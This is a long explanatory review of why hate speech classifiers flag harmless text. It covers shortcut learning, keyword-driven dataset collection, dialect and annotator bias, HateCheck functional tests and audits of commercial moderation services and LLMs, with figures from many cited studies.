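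Meanings sometimes change too. "Gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult in Britain. This is roughly the reverse of the *Diät* problem, since an older classifier would miss the insult. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For GPT-4o, the best model overall, F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts and stayed at about 0.74 on other posts. Most models became worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that the models rely on older associations.

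Part of this trend, however, arises simply because hateful posts became rarer. The scores of one small model, which never marked any post as hateful, imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. As that share falls, F1 on hateful posts drops even if the classifier makes errors at the same rates. Earlier studies also support the wider finding. *HALTT* (2026), which builds a dictionary of hateful word senses covering more than a century, reviews them and reports that classifiers consistently do much worse on posts from long before or after their training period.

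### What reading the context can fix

A model such as BERT can learn from tweets about a *Diätenerhöhung* to associate politicians' pay with hate and still not flag a tweet about losing weight, because it represents the two senses of *Diät* differently. This should prevent most errors caused by a shared spelling.

If a word sense occurs in the training data only beside hate, the labels give the model no reason to treat it as harmless. Suppose every training tweet about politicians' pay is labelled hateful. The rules "flag attacks on groups" and "flag anything about politicians' pay" may then fit these tweets equally well. A neutral news report about politicians' pay would fit only the first rule, but the training data does not contain one. The model may still lean towards the right rule because of what it learned from ordinary text before fine-tuning.

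Recent theory suggests that training often favours the wrong rule when it is the simpler one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a small neural network on a task that fits Gardner's ideal. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. They then added a third input that usually agrees with the label. The network learned this shortcut first and exponentially fast, which held back its learning of the real pattern. When almost no examples contradicted the shortcut, accuracy approached 100% on the usual cases and zero on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the real pattern without the shortcut. With a fixed share of exceptions, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real pattern too, though it keeps the shortcut. Detecting hate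 speech is easier than this task because abusive words carry some information by themselves.

A related theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when the spurious feature is learned faster:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and the real feature, and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. For a word that agrees 66% of the time, like *müssen*, the factor in brackets is 0.32, so the word would have to be more than three times as strong a signal as the real feature to dominate early training. At 99%, it would only have to be slightly stronger. Common words with mild imbalances are therefore less likely to dominate early training than a topic that appears almost only in hateful posts.

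Calabrese and colleagues found the problem even in a model that reads context. They fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma-2-9B to mark threatening speech in human-written posts. It scored 73.8 on other posts from the same dataset but 56.6 on generated posts in which every expression appeared equally often with every target. Some generated posts are odd because they join phrases that nobody would combine. But a model trained on the generated posts scored 73.0 on the human-written ones, so the drop is probably not due only to the change of dataset. In the human-written posts, certain expressions go with certain groups, and the model had apparently learned those pairings.

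Making a model larger does not necessarily solve this problem. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people whose surnames predicted details such as their birthplace, with an adjustable strength. Models trained on these profiles confidently gave wrong answers that fit the surname pattern, and making the models up to ten times larger did not help. GPT-5 and other large models also answered factual questions more confidently when the names in them often occur together on Wikipedia, even when the answers were wrong. The paper proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a method that generalises well will pick up strong correlations and apply them confidently to new cases, even if it has also memorised every training example.

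Their experiments were about facts, but if a hate speech classifier makes the same kind of mistake, it will give a high score to a false positive caused by a strong association. Raising the threshold will then remove lower-scoring flags first and leave this one in place.

A written policy gives a large language model information that the labels lack, such as a statement that mentioning a group is not an attack. But the model learned language from text in which some groups' names often appear beside abuse, and the policy does not undo this. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compares prompted models' answers to sentences that differ only in the identity term. The models' stated criteria for hate speech changed with the group, and their errors followed the pattern that researchers had found in fine-tuned classifiers in 2021. Adding a definition that did not mention immigrants made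 one model stop counting attacks on them as hate speech. Such gaps lead to missed attacks rather than false positives, but they come from the same dependence on which group a sentence names.

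## Studies of training data: keywords, authors and annotators

If a harmless word becomes a sign of hate because of the posts it appeared in, the explanation should lie in how those posts were collected and who labelled them. For *Diät*, the explanation was the choice of accounts. Researchers have since examined many other collections, measuring which words go with the hateful label and tracing them to the search that found the posts, the people who wrote them or the annotators.

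### Why datasets begin with a search

Hate speech is too rare to collect at random. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, a broader category than hate speech. At those rates, annotators would have to read between about 33,000 and a million random tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones. None of the six English datasets they compared is a purely random sample. Some dataset builders start from a random sample and add posts by people with a record of abuse, such as users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. Others search for words, topics or pages that tend to attract abuse, so they largely decide what the posts are about.

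Bertram, Schäfer and Mandl (2023), in *Comparative Survey of German Hate Speech Datasets*, listed the words most strongly tied to hateful posts in nine German datasets. Their measure, mutual information, favours words that are frequent as well as unevenly spread between hateful and neutral posts. Five of the datasets show how much the search matters:

| Dataset | How the builders found the posts | Some of the words most tied to hate |
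|---|---|---|
| IWG Hatespeech | ten hashtags, during the refugee crisis | refugee, child, woman, swimming pool |
| GermEval 2018 | timelines of about 100 users | Merkel, woman, German, stupid |
| Covid2021 | accounts spreading misinformation, their followers' replies, and topic words | corona, stupid, Merkel, virus |
| Telegram | 51 channels known for hate, and channels linked to them | child, give, people, sick |
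| HASOC 2020 | posts flagged by an earlier classifier, plus 5% of the rest | swear words, stupid, German, free of charge |

The word *Schwimmbad* (swimming pool) presumably comes from tweets about alleged assaults by refugees at pools. That dataset has only 469 tweets, 110 of them hateful, so a few tweets may have been enough to put the word on the list.

For HASOC 2020, a classifier trained on earlier datasets picked tweets, and annotators then labelled them. Harmless tweets that the old classifier had wrongly flagged therefore entered the new data with the correct label, and these examples can lower the weight of a misleading word. The drawback is that the new data contains little of the hate that the old classifier missed.

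The organisers of GermEval 2018 noticed that some harmless words were frequent in the offensive tweets and absent from the others, so they added tweets containing these words to balance the topics. "Merkel" and "woman" still head the list for their data. Bertram and colleagues also compared the overall vocabulary of hateful and neutral posts and found little difference within most of the datasets. They take this as a sign that a classifier is less likely to memorise words specific to one class. But a single word like *Schwimmbad* would hardly change an average over the whole vocabulary.

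Collecting tweets by keyword can also lower the weight a classifier gives a word. The search terms for the 2017 Davidson data came from HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a simple word-weighting classifier on that data and found negative weights for "charlie", "bird" and "yankees". HateBase lists all three, but their main meanings are harmless, so the search brought in many harmless tweets that contained them.

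### Football commentators

The best-known case in English is a dataset that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, once the most frequently used for hate speech detection. They searched Twitter for terms likely to occur alongside abuse. Many of the resulting tweets discuss women in sport, particularly whether women should be football commentators, and these tweets often contain sexist remarks.

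Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in this dataset by pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ (share of abusive tweets among those with the word / share of abusive tweets overall)

About 35% of the tweets are abusive, so a word that occurs only in abusive tweets gets the maximum score of log₂(1/0.353), or about 1.5. The four highest-ranked words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and "sport" ranked eighth. In a Twitter dataset that was close to a random sample, the top ten were all insults, swear words or variants of the n-word.

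Other datasets built by topic had similar problems. In one about antisemitism and other hatred, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the words most predictive of abuse because of the antisemitic belief that Jews control the American media. Nearly 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, although only 14% of all the posts were abusive. In a Facebook dataset, ordinary Arabic first names were strongly associated with abuse.

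A ranking like this can show where a cue came from, but a classifier trained on the data may not use it. PMI also ignores frequency, as Bertram and colleagues point out, so among words that occur only in abusive tweets, one that occurs once gets the same top score as one that occurs 300 times. To see whether a classifier would use the cues, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive. At least 325 of the roughly 350 flagged tweets were therefore harmless, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless tweets that were flagged, was at least 68%. This is much stronger evidence than the report of a positive weight for *Diät*, because here harmless posts were actually flagged.

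The same cues had made the classifier look good in tests. Wiegand and colleagues measured performance by macro F1. For one class, F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 0.39 on this dataset.

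| Test of the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, all words | 0.80 |
| Same dataset, without the 17 search terms | 0.76 |
| Same dataset, without 25 topic words such as "football" | 0.75 |
| Five other datasets | 0.53 to 0.62 |

The 25 topic words make up about 0.2% of the vocabulary. Wiegand and colleagues chose them by hand from the 100 highest-ranked words, so other misleading words remained and the drop understates the effect. The drop on other datasets is larger, but this may be partly because annotators of Wikipedia comments and annotators of sexist tweets were looking for slightly different things. Still, classifiers trained on the two large datasets closest to random samples scored about 0.85 on each other's posts, although one contains tweets and the other Wikipedia comments.

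Three accounts also wrote most of the abusive tweets in the dataset. One wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets (99%), and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well by recognising these three users' style and topics. Two research groups had reported better results after giving their classifiers information about the author, but they tested this only on the same dataset. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author and adding random tweets that contain the suspect words, since most such tweets will be harmless. They tested neither remedy, and they expected the second to leave other misleading words in place.

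Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, questioned how much of this is due to the search, because the six datasets came from different places and the differences between them could reflect the platform instead. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from a single collection, either at random or by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". F1 for the abusive class was 0.66 for the random samples and 0.52 for the topic samples on Wikipedia comments, and 0.34 and 0.29 on comments from news sites. The difference between the two sources was larger than the difference between the sampling methods.

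Razo and Kübler's result does not undermine the football finding, because they measured how well classifiers detect abuse within the same sample and did not test them on harmless posts about the chosen topics from elsewhere. They did find a problem with a list of abusive words that Wiegand helped compile and that others use to decide whether a post is openly abusive. Three native speakers checked its 551 abusive entries, and only 151 remained in the checked version. The original included "aloof" and "gossip".

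### An insult list and tweets to German politicians

Searching for insults rather than topics still collects some tweets that are not abusive. Weissenbacher and Kruschwitz (2024), in *Analyzing Offensive Language and Hate Speech in Political Discourse*, started with 2.2 million tweets that mentioned members of the German parliament between February and April 2022. They kept tweets containing a word from an online list of more than 6,000 German insults, then used a separate program to keep only those with a negative tone, which left 86,000. Five annotators labelled each of 1,250 of these tweets, and 63.9% were hateful or offensive, 28.7% were neither, and the rest were unclear.

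The harmless 28.7% of the tweets all contain a listed insult and sound negative, so the classifier could learn from them that neither is enough to make a tweet harmful. There were too few harmless tweets to match the number of harmful ones, so Weissenbacher and Kruschwitz added some from GermEval 2018. This raised the macro F1 of one model by 8%. The added tweets were four years older and often about refugees, so a model may have been able to recognise some of them by their subject.

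The final system took a majority vote among three neural language models. It reached a macro F1 of 0.94 on the test set, where it found 153 of 159 hateful or offensive tweets. Weissenbacher and Kruschwitz then ran it on 100 random tweets. Annotators judged 17 of these hateful or offensive, and the system found 14 of the 17, with a macro F1 of 0.85.

The paper does not give the number of false positives, but the score implies that there were six. The system then flagged 20 tweets, 14 of them correctly, so its precision was 0.70, its recall 0.82 and its F1 for the hateful class 0.76. The F1 for the harmless class was 0.94, which makes the average 0.85. The system wrongly flagged 6 of the 83 harmless tweets, or about 7%. Part of the drop in average F1 from 0.94 to 0.85 occurred because hateful tweets were rarer in the random sample. With the same error rates on an evenly split set, the average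 would have been about 0.88, so most of the drop comes from more errors, though with only 17 hateful tweets chance could explain much of it.

The system flagged 456,374 of the 2.2 million tweets, or 20.5%, close to the 20 in 100 it flagged in the small sample. If 30% of those flags were wrong, as in the sample, the system labeled about 137,000 harmless tweets as hateful or offensive. The sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be from 70,000 to 240,000.

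Such errors could affect the political findings. "Putin" was a frequent word in the flagged tweets about the far-right AfD, and the training tweets came from the first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The system flagged 14.8% of tweets from the summer of 2021, before the war. This may be because the public mood was better then, as Weissenbacher and Kruschwitz suggest, but a system that had learned to treat words about the war as signs of abuse would produce the same difference. They acknowledge that their selection method could cause bias and say that without it they would have needed many more annotators.

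### One sentence pattern about identity groups

The search used to collect tweets can also shape the grammar of a dataset. For a dataset of subtle hate speech published in 2022, Wiegand and two co-authors looked for tweets in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women were the subject of a negative verb, as in the claim that Muslims "bungle everything". Annotators judged 57% of the tweets hateful. Because the harmless tweets name the same groups, the mention of a group is only a weak clue to the label.

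Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, tested whether classifiers trained on this data could recognise hate against identity groups in tweets with more varied sentences. Three older types of classifier scored 0.71 to 0.74 on tweets from the same dataset and 0.51 to 0.59 on the varied tweets, which is not much better than guessing.

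The tweets without identity hate in the second test were difficult. Earlier annotators had labelled all of them abusive, and the new annotators judged nearly all of them abusive but not about identity groups. When Parent and colleagues replaced them with tweets that the earlier annotators had found harmless, one classifier improved by one point and the other two became worse, one by seven points. Differences between the groups explained only part of the loss. The scores were 0.52 to 0.65 on hate against the four original groups and 0.51 to 0.57 on hate against other groups. Adding a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.71.

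Parent and colleagues conclude that the search pattern had biased the data. This is likely, but the added tweets also covered new topics and were labelled by different annotators, so the improvement cannot be attributed to sentence structure alone. They also left out large language models because these might already have seen the test tweets. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a model that has learned grammar from a large body of ordinary text would perform.

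### Dialect and the offensive label

Labels can introduce an association even if the search was reasonable. Sap and colleagues studied this for African American English, a dialect that many African Americans use some of the time. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and census data about who lived there.

In the Davidson data, the correlation between this dialect score and the label "offensive" was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In another large Twitter dataset, by Antigoni-Maria Founta and others, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.36. Single words did not explain these figures, which barely changed when Sap and colleagues removed all tweets containing a particular word, testing one word at a time. The exception was the label "hateful" in the Founta data, whose correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without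 tweets containing two variants of the n-word that are common in African American English.

They trained a classifier on each dataset to see whether it would use the association, and compared false positive rates on held-out tweets. A category's false positive rate is the share of tweets outside the category that the classifier put into it.

| Training data and category | African American English | White-aligned English |
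|---|---|---|
| Davidson, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The large gaps are in the false positive rates for offensive and abusive language. The rates for hate speech are low, and in the Davidson data the rate is higher for white-aligned tweets. How much the classifier would harm speakers of the dialect therefore depends on whether a platform acts on offensive language as well as hate speech. The problem would not have shown up in overall accuracy. The Davidson classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. The first figure is probably higher because annotators had labelled so many of those tweets offensive that calling nearly all of them offensive was usually correct.

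Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The Davidson classifier gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for tweets by white people. Sap and colleagues say they did not test the assumption behind this comparison, that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

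Annotators usually see only the text of a tweet. In an experiment on the crowd work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, Sap and colleagues had three groups of workers judge 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, with five judgments per tweet from each group. The control group saw only the tweet. The second group also saw an estimate of its dialect, and the third was told whether the tweet's author was probably Black, white or of another background. The workers judged whether the tweet could be offensive to anyone and whether it offended them personally.

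For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the control group's answers to the first question were "yes", compared with 33.1% among workers who knew the dialect and 30.1% among those who knew the author's likely race. Knowing the likely race also made workers less likely to find a tweet offensive themselves. For this second question, 18.0% of their answers were "yes", compared with 26.9% in the control group. Knowing the dialect made no significant difference to the answers to the second question.

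The experiment shows that the same tweet can get a different label when annotators know more about its author. The information may not have been the only cause, because the instructions for the two informed groups also stated that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some workers may have followed that hint, or may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. About three quarters of the workers were white. With the extra information, almost a third of the answers were still "yes", and some of those tweets were no doubt offensive.

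The search probably contributed to the dialect association too. HateBase terms include words that many speakers of African American English use casually, so the search would have brought in everyday tweets in the dialect, which annotators without context then judged by the same words. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) quotes a tweet from the Davidson data that annotators had labelled offensive, in which the writer jokes that a woman is obsessed with her boyfriend and admits to being just as bad.

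Labels also depend on who the annotators are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Such annotators would produce a dataset with both wrongly flagged tweets and missed attacks. Users of a dataset can rarely check for this, because only 12 of 63 datasets of offensive language came with detailed information about the annotators, according to a review cited in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023).

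### What later studies confirm and complicate

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern. They trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five labelled tweets in African American English as abusive more often than tweets in standard English. Davidson and Weber had helped to build the 2017 dataset. The problem has persisted in at least one widely used neural model, toxic-bert, which scores comments for toxicity. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that its average score for African American English was 1.8 times as high as for standard English, and 8.8 times as high in the category "identity hate". These ratios compare average scores, so the number of people flagged would still depend on the threshold.

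Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*. They trained three neural classifiers on 83,077 English tweets with information about the race and gender of each tweet's author. Before any attempt to remove bias, none of the three had a higher false positive rate for non-white authors than for white ones. The study does not refute the dialect findings, since "non-white" covers several groups and many of the authors may not write in African American English. But the bias does depend on the dataset, so a classifier trained on a new one needs its own test.

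The biggest change since 2019 is that researchers and companies now often use large language models instead of people to label data. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote the same 20 short messages in both standard and African American English and asked 19 models whether each was toxic. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often. The average difference was 9 percentage points for whether the messages were toxic and 15 for whether they expressed anger.

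Both versions had the same content, so these differences cannot come from one group's tweets being more offensive. Sap and colleagues had to assume that this was not the cause of the differences they found. But 20 invented messages are a small sample, and they may exaggerate the dialect by using more of its features than ordinary posts do. The 19 models probably learned from much of the same text, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

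The same preference appears in reward models, which learn from human judgments to score a chatbot's answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English than to equivalents in mainstream English, and agreed with human preferences 4% less often on the African American English texts. A chatbot trained with these models might then label posts, and a smaller classifier might learn from those labels.

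Sap and colleagues' remedy is harder to apply here than it looks. A model's prompt can include the author's dialect, but *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warned that giving human annotators such hints is tricky. Törnberg doubts that the usual check, comparing a small sample of a model's labels with human ones, will reveal the bias. If the human annotators also penalise the dialect, their labels will agree with the model's, and the model will look reliable.

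## Tests of finished classifiers: constructed sentences, chosen posts and word-level explanations

Jaki and De Smedt could trace the mistake about *Diät* because they had the training tweets and could read the classifier's weights. A newspaper that buys a moderation service can only send it texts and read the scores or verdicts that come back, so what it learns depends on the texts it sends.

### Two sentences and one changed word

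The simplest test uses two sentences that differ in a single word. If both are harmless, the classifier should flag neither, and the difference between their scores measures the effect of the changed word.

*Diät* makes this slightly harder, because the tester wants to know about two senses with one spelling. The plural helps, since the word after it can settle the sense:

- *Heute geht es um die Diäten der Abgeordneten* (today's topic is the pay of members of parliament)
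- *Heute geht es um die Diäten der Patienten* (today's topic is the patients' diets)

The two scores alone do not isolate the effect of *Diäten*, because the classifier may also have learned something about members of parliament or patients. The tester therefore writes a second version of each sentence, replacing *Diäten* with *Termine* (appointments). The table gives the scores from the small letter-based classifier described earlier, which had been corrected only once, after a hateful tweet about a *Diätenerhöhung*.

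| Sentence about | With *Diäten* | With *Termine* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| members of parliament | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| patients | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The one point in the *Termine* column comes from the letters *ten*, which end both *Abgeordneten* and *Patienten*. *Diäten* adds four points in both rows, so a tester could tell without seeing the weights that this classifier does not separate the two senses. A model that reads context might show a large difference for members' pay and almost none for patients' diets. That would still be a fault, because a neutral sentence about members' pay is also harmless.

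A difference in scores produces a false positive only if it moves a text over the threshold, so testers also have to check how the classifier labelled each text. A single pair is weak evidence because *Termine* has associations of its own and another replacement might give a different result, so testers repeat the comparison with many sentences. The bigger limitation is that they must already suspect a word before they test it, and few people would think of testing the word for a diet.

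### HateCheck and its German version

Researchers know some kinds of harmless text that classifiers often get wrong. Paul Röttger and others collected these in HateCheck, a set of English test sentences published in 2021. They borrowed the idea from software testing, where engineers check each function of a program separately. They chose 29 such tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate in Britain, the United States and Germany.

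Some of the tests contain hate speech, such as threats and slurs. The others contain harmless sentences that resemble it. These sentences name a protected group in a neutral or friendly way, use swear words without attacking anyone, or quote a hateful remark to reject it, which researchers call counter-speech. The English set also has reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use without contempt, and slur homonyms, which are harmless words spelled like a slur. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective API had fewer problems than the research models in the English tests, but still had trouble with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs.

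*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten more languages, including German. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally. Most of the sentences come from templates with a blank for the group's name. German needs several versions of each blank because the form of the name changes with its role in the sentence. Three annotators checked each of the 36,582 sentences across the ten languages.

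The researchers dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and slur homonyms because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalents. The German version therefore has no homonym test, which would have been the closest to the case of *Diät*. Such a test would probably not have included the word anyway, since neither of its senses is a slur.

Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on a neural model pretrained on large amounts of text in many languages, including 198 million Twitter posts. They fine-tuned it on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets labelled for hate speech. Its training included no German hate speech labels, so the German results show what carried over from the other languages. The table gives the false positive rate for each kind of harmless sentence.

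| Harmless sentences that | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| swear without attacking anyone | 9% | 21% |
| mention a protected group neutrally | 32% | 16% |
| say something positive about a protected group | 41% | 19% |
| negate a hateful statement | 71% | 66% |
| quote hate speech in order to condemn it | 68% | 62% |
| condemn hate speech by referring to it directly | 65% | 68% |
| insult an object | 34% | 26% |
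| insult a person, but not as a member of a protected group | 32% | 40% |
| insult an unprotected group, such as a profession | 66% | 43% |

The model handled swearing well in German. It also caught 90% of the hateful sentences with swear words, so it was not simply ignoring those words. But it wrongly flagged most sentences in which somebody rejects hatred, even in Italian, for which it had trained on about 6,700 tweets. The Italian data may have helped with identity terms, the words that name groups, but the model apparently did not learn from it how negation changes the meaning of a sentence.

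Röttger and colleagues count flags on insults to professions as errors only because they limit hate speech to abuse aimed at protected groups. A platform that forbids all abuse would consider some of these flags correct.

The rates for harmless sentences should also be read alongside the results for hateful ones, because a classifier that flags very little will pass most harmless sentences even if it can't tell the two apart. In Polish the model wrongly flagged only 11% of the neutral sentences about protected groups, but it caught only 51% of the attacks that used slurs. Röttger and colleagues caution that their tests can reveal a weakness but cannot establish that a model is good in general. The sentences average only 8.5 words, and the test set covers only the kinds of mistake its builders knew about.

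Ordinary test data had not revealed these weaknesses. On new tweets from its own three datasets, the model scored a macro F1 of 84.7 in Spanish, 76.3 in Italian and 73.3 in Portuguese, but on the constructed sentences it scored between 68 and 70 in all three languages. Part of the large drop in Spanish may come from the mix of constructed sentences, more than two thirds of which are hateful.

### Five commercial services

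Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered four of them. The fifth was Perspective, whose users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help its users move to another service.

The texts came from four datasets with existing labels. Civil Comments contains fairly long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts that rely on stereotypes, and ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences that imply hate. Each cell of the table gives the false positive rate, followed by the share of hateful texts that the service missed.

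| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

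The reported 33.2% miss rate for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen looks wrong. The service's reported accuracy is 70.3%, which, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

Google's service had the highest false positive rate on all four datasets. ToxiGen has 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and the service flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have set the service to be cautious so that a moderator can review the flags. But an operator that deleted everything the service flagged would remove nearly all the sentences about Jewish people in this sample.

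A service's false positive rate can vary widely between datasets. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments and 42.3% of those in HateXplain. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published Civil Comments, so Perspective may have done well there partly because the comments resemble its training data. But Amazon's service, which has no such connection, shows a similar contrast. The harmless texts in HateXplain are evidently harder to classify, probably because they share more words with the hateful ones.

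Some of the errors are due to the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues also report the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold and is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 82.9% but an accuracy of only 61.6%. It usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, but most of the hateful texts stayed below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them, though with more false positives than the 1.2% in the table.

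These percentages are not estimates for ordinary posts. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the researchers kept only texts on which all annotators agreed, which removed borderline cases. They also chose the categories of each service that best matched each dataset and used the highest score, so a text needed a high score in only one category, which probably increased the number of false positives. Google and the other owners may have changed their services since 2024.

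Comparing error rates between groups has another weakness, because the texts about one group may be harder to classify than those about another. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also ran a word-swap test. They made 34 pairs of neutral terms, one for a minority and one for a majority group, and swapped them in real posts from HateXplain and in artificial sentences written by Lucas Dixon and others in 2018, which gave about 35,000 sentence pairs. The minority term usually raised the score. The average difference was large for "gay", at 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader label LGBTQ+. It was small for several other groups, and terms for Latin American people often got lower scores than "white".

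OpenAI's service showed the least difference between groups. Google's result is puzzling because its service had extremely high false positive rates for some groups but only modest differences in the swap test. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" were responsible. Another possible cause is that a swap test only compares groups with each other. If a service raises the score for "Muslim" and "Christian" equally, the test shows no difference, even if both sentences end up above the threshold. Replacing the identity term with a word that names no group, as *Termine* replaced *Diäten* above, would reveal the increase.

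### The same sentence in seven systems

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested whether seven moderation systems apply the same idea of hate speech, which affects how much the choice of system matters to the person posting. Four were general models that can be given any task in words: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large. The other three were OpenAI's moderation service, Mistral's moderation service and Perspective.

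*AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* (Petrova, 2025) describes a test in which each sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and one of 55 phrases common in hate speech. These made 13,750 combinations, and adding calls to action of varying severity to some of them brought the total to more than 1.3 million sentences. Because sentences about different groups were otherwise identical, any difference in how a system rated them came from the group's name.

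The systems agreed most about attacks based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and less about those on groups defined by education, interests or social class. Their scores for the same hateful sentence about "woke people" varied very widely. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to classify material as hate speech. Several of the general models also seemed to apply different thresholds to different groups, so a mild insult to one group could count as hate speech while an insult to another had to be much harsher.

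Most of these disagreements concern hostile sentences, so they show that the systems differ on what counts as hate speech but do not give a false positive rate. To measure false positives, Fasching and Lelkes added sentences that were neutral or positive about a group. According to Petrova, most of the systems did not flag the positive ones. Mistral's moderation service and Perspective made more mistakes, mainly when the sentence praised a group such as white nationalists.

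It is debatable whether these flags are mistakes. A sentence saying that white nationalists are wonderful attacks nobody, but many platforms would still not want it. The test does show that a group's name can outweigh the rest of the sentence. The systems also disagreed about sentences that combine a slur with praise, such as one that uses the slur to name a group and says all its members are great people. Some flagged these sentences because of the slur, and others passed them because of the praise. Either verdict is defensible, since a slur can insult people even in a friendly sentence.

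### Reclaimed slurs

Members of the targeted group are best placed to judge whether a slur is reclaimed. Chance and Chang used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, an anti-gay slur and a sexist slur). At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the group. For about 59% of the posts, the majority said it was.

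Chance and Chang gave the posts to Perspective and to eight systems based on language models, four general and four specialised for moderation. Agreement with the community members ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected at random and 1 is perfect agreement. It was highest for the sexist slur. For the n-word, nearly all the systems scored below 0. One specialised model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

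A system that labelled every post as reclaimed would be right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, when given definitions in the prompt. Specialised models were not consistently better than general ones. Chance and Chang conclude that whether a reclaimed post stays up may depend mostly on which supplier the platform has chosen.

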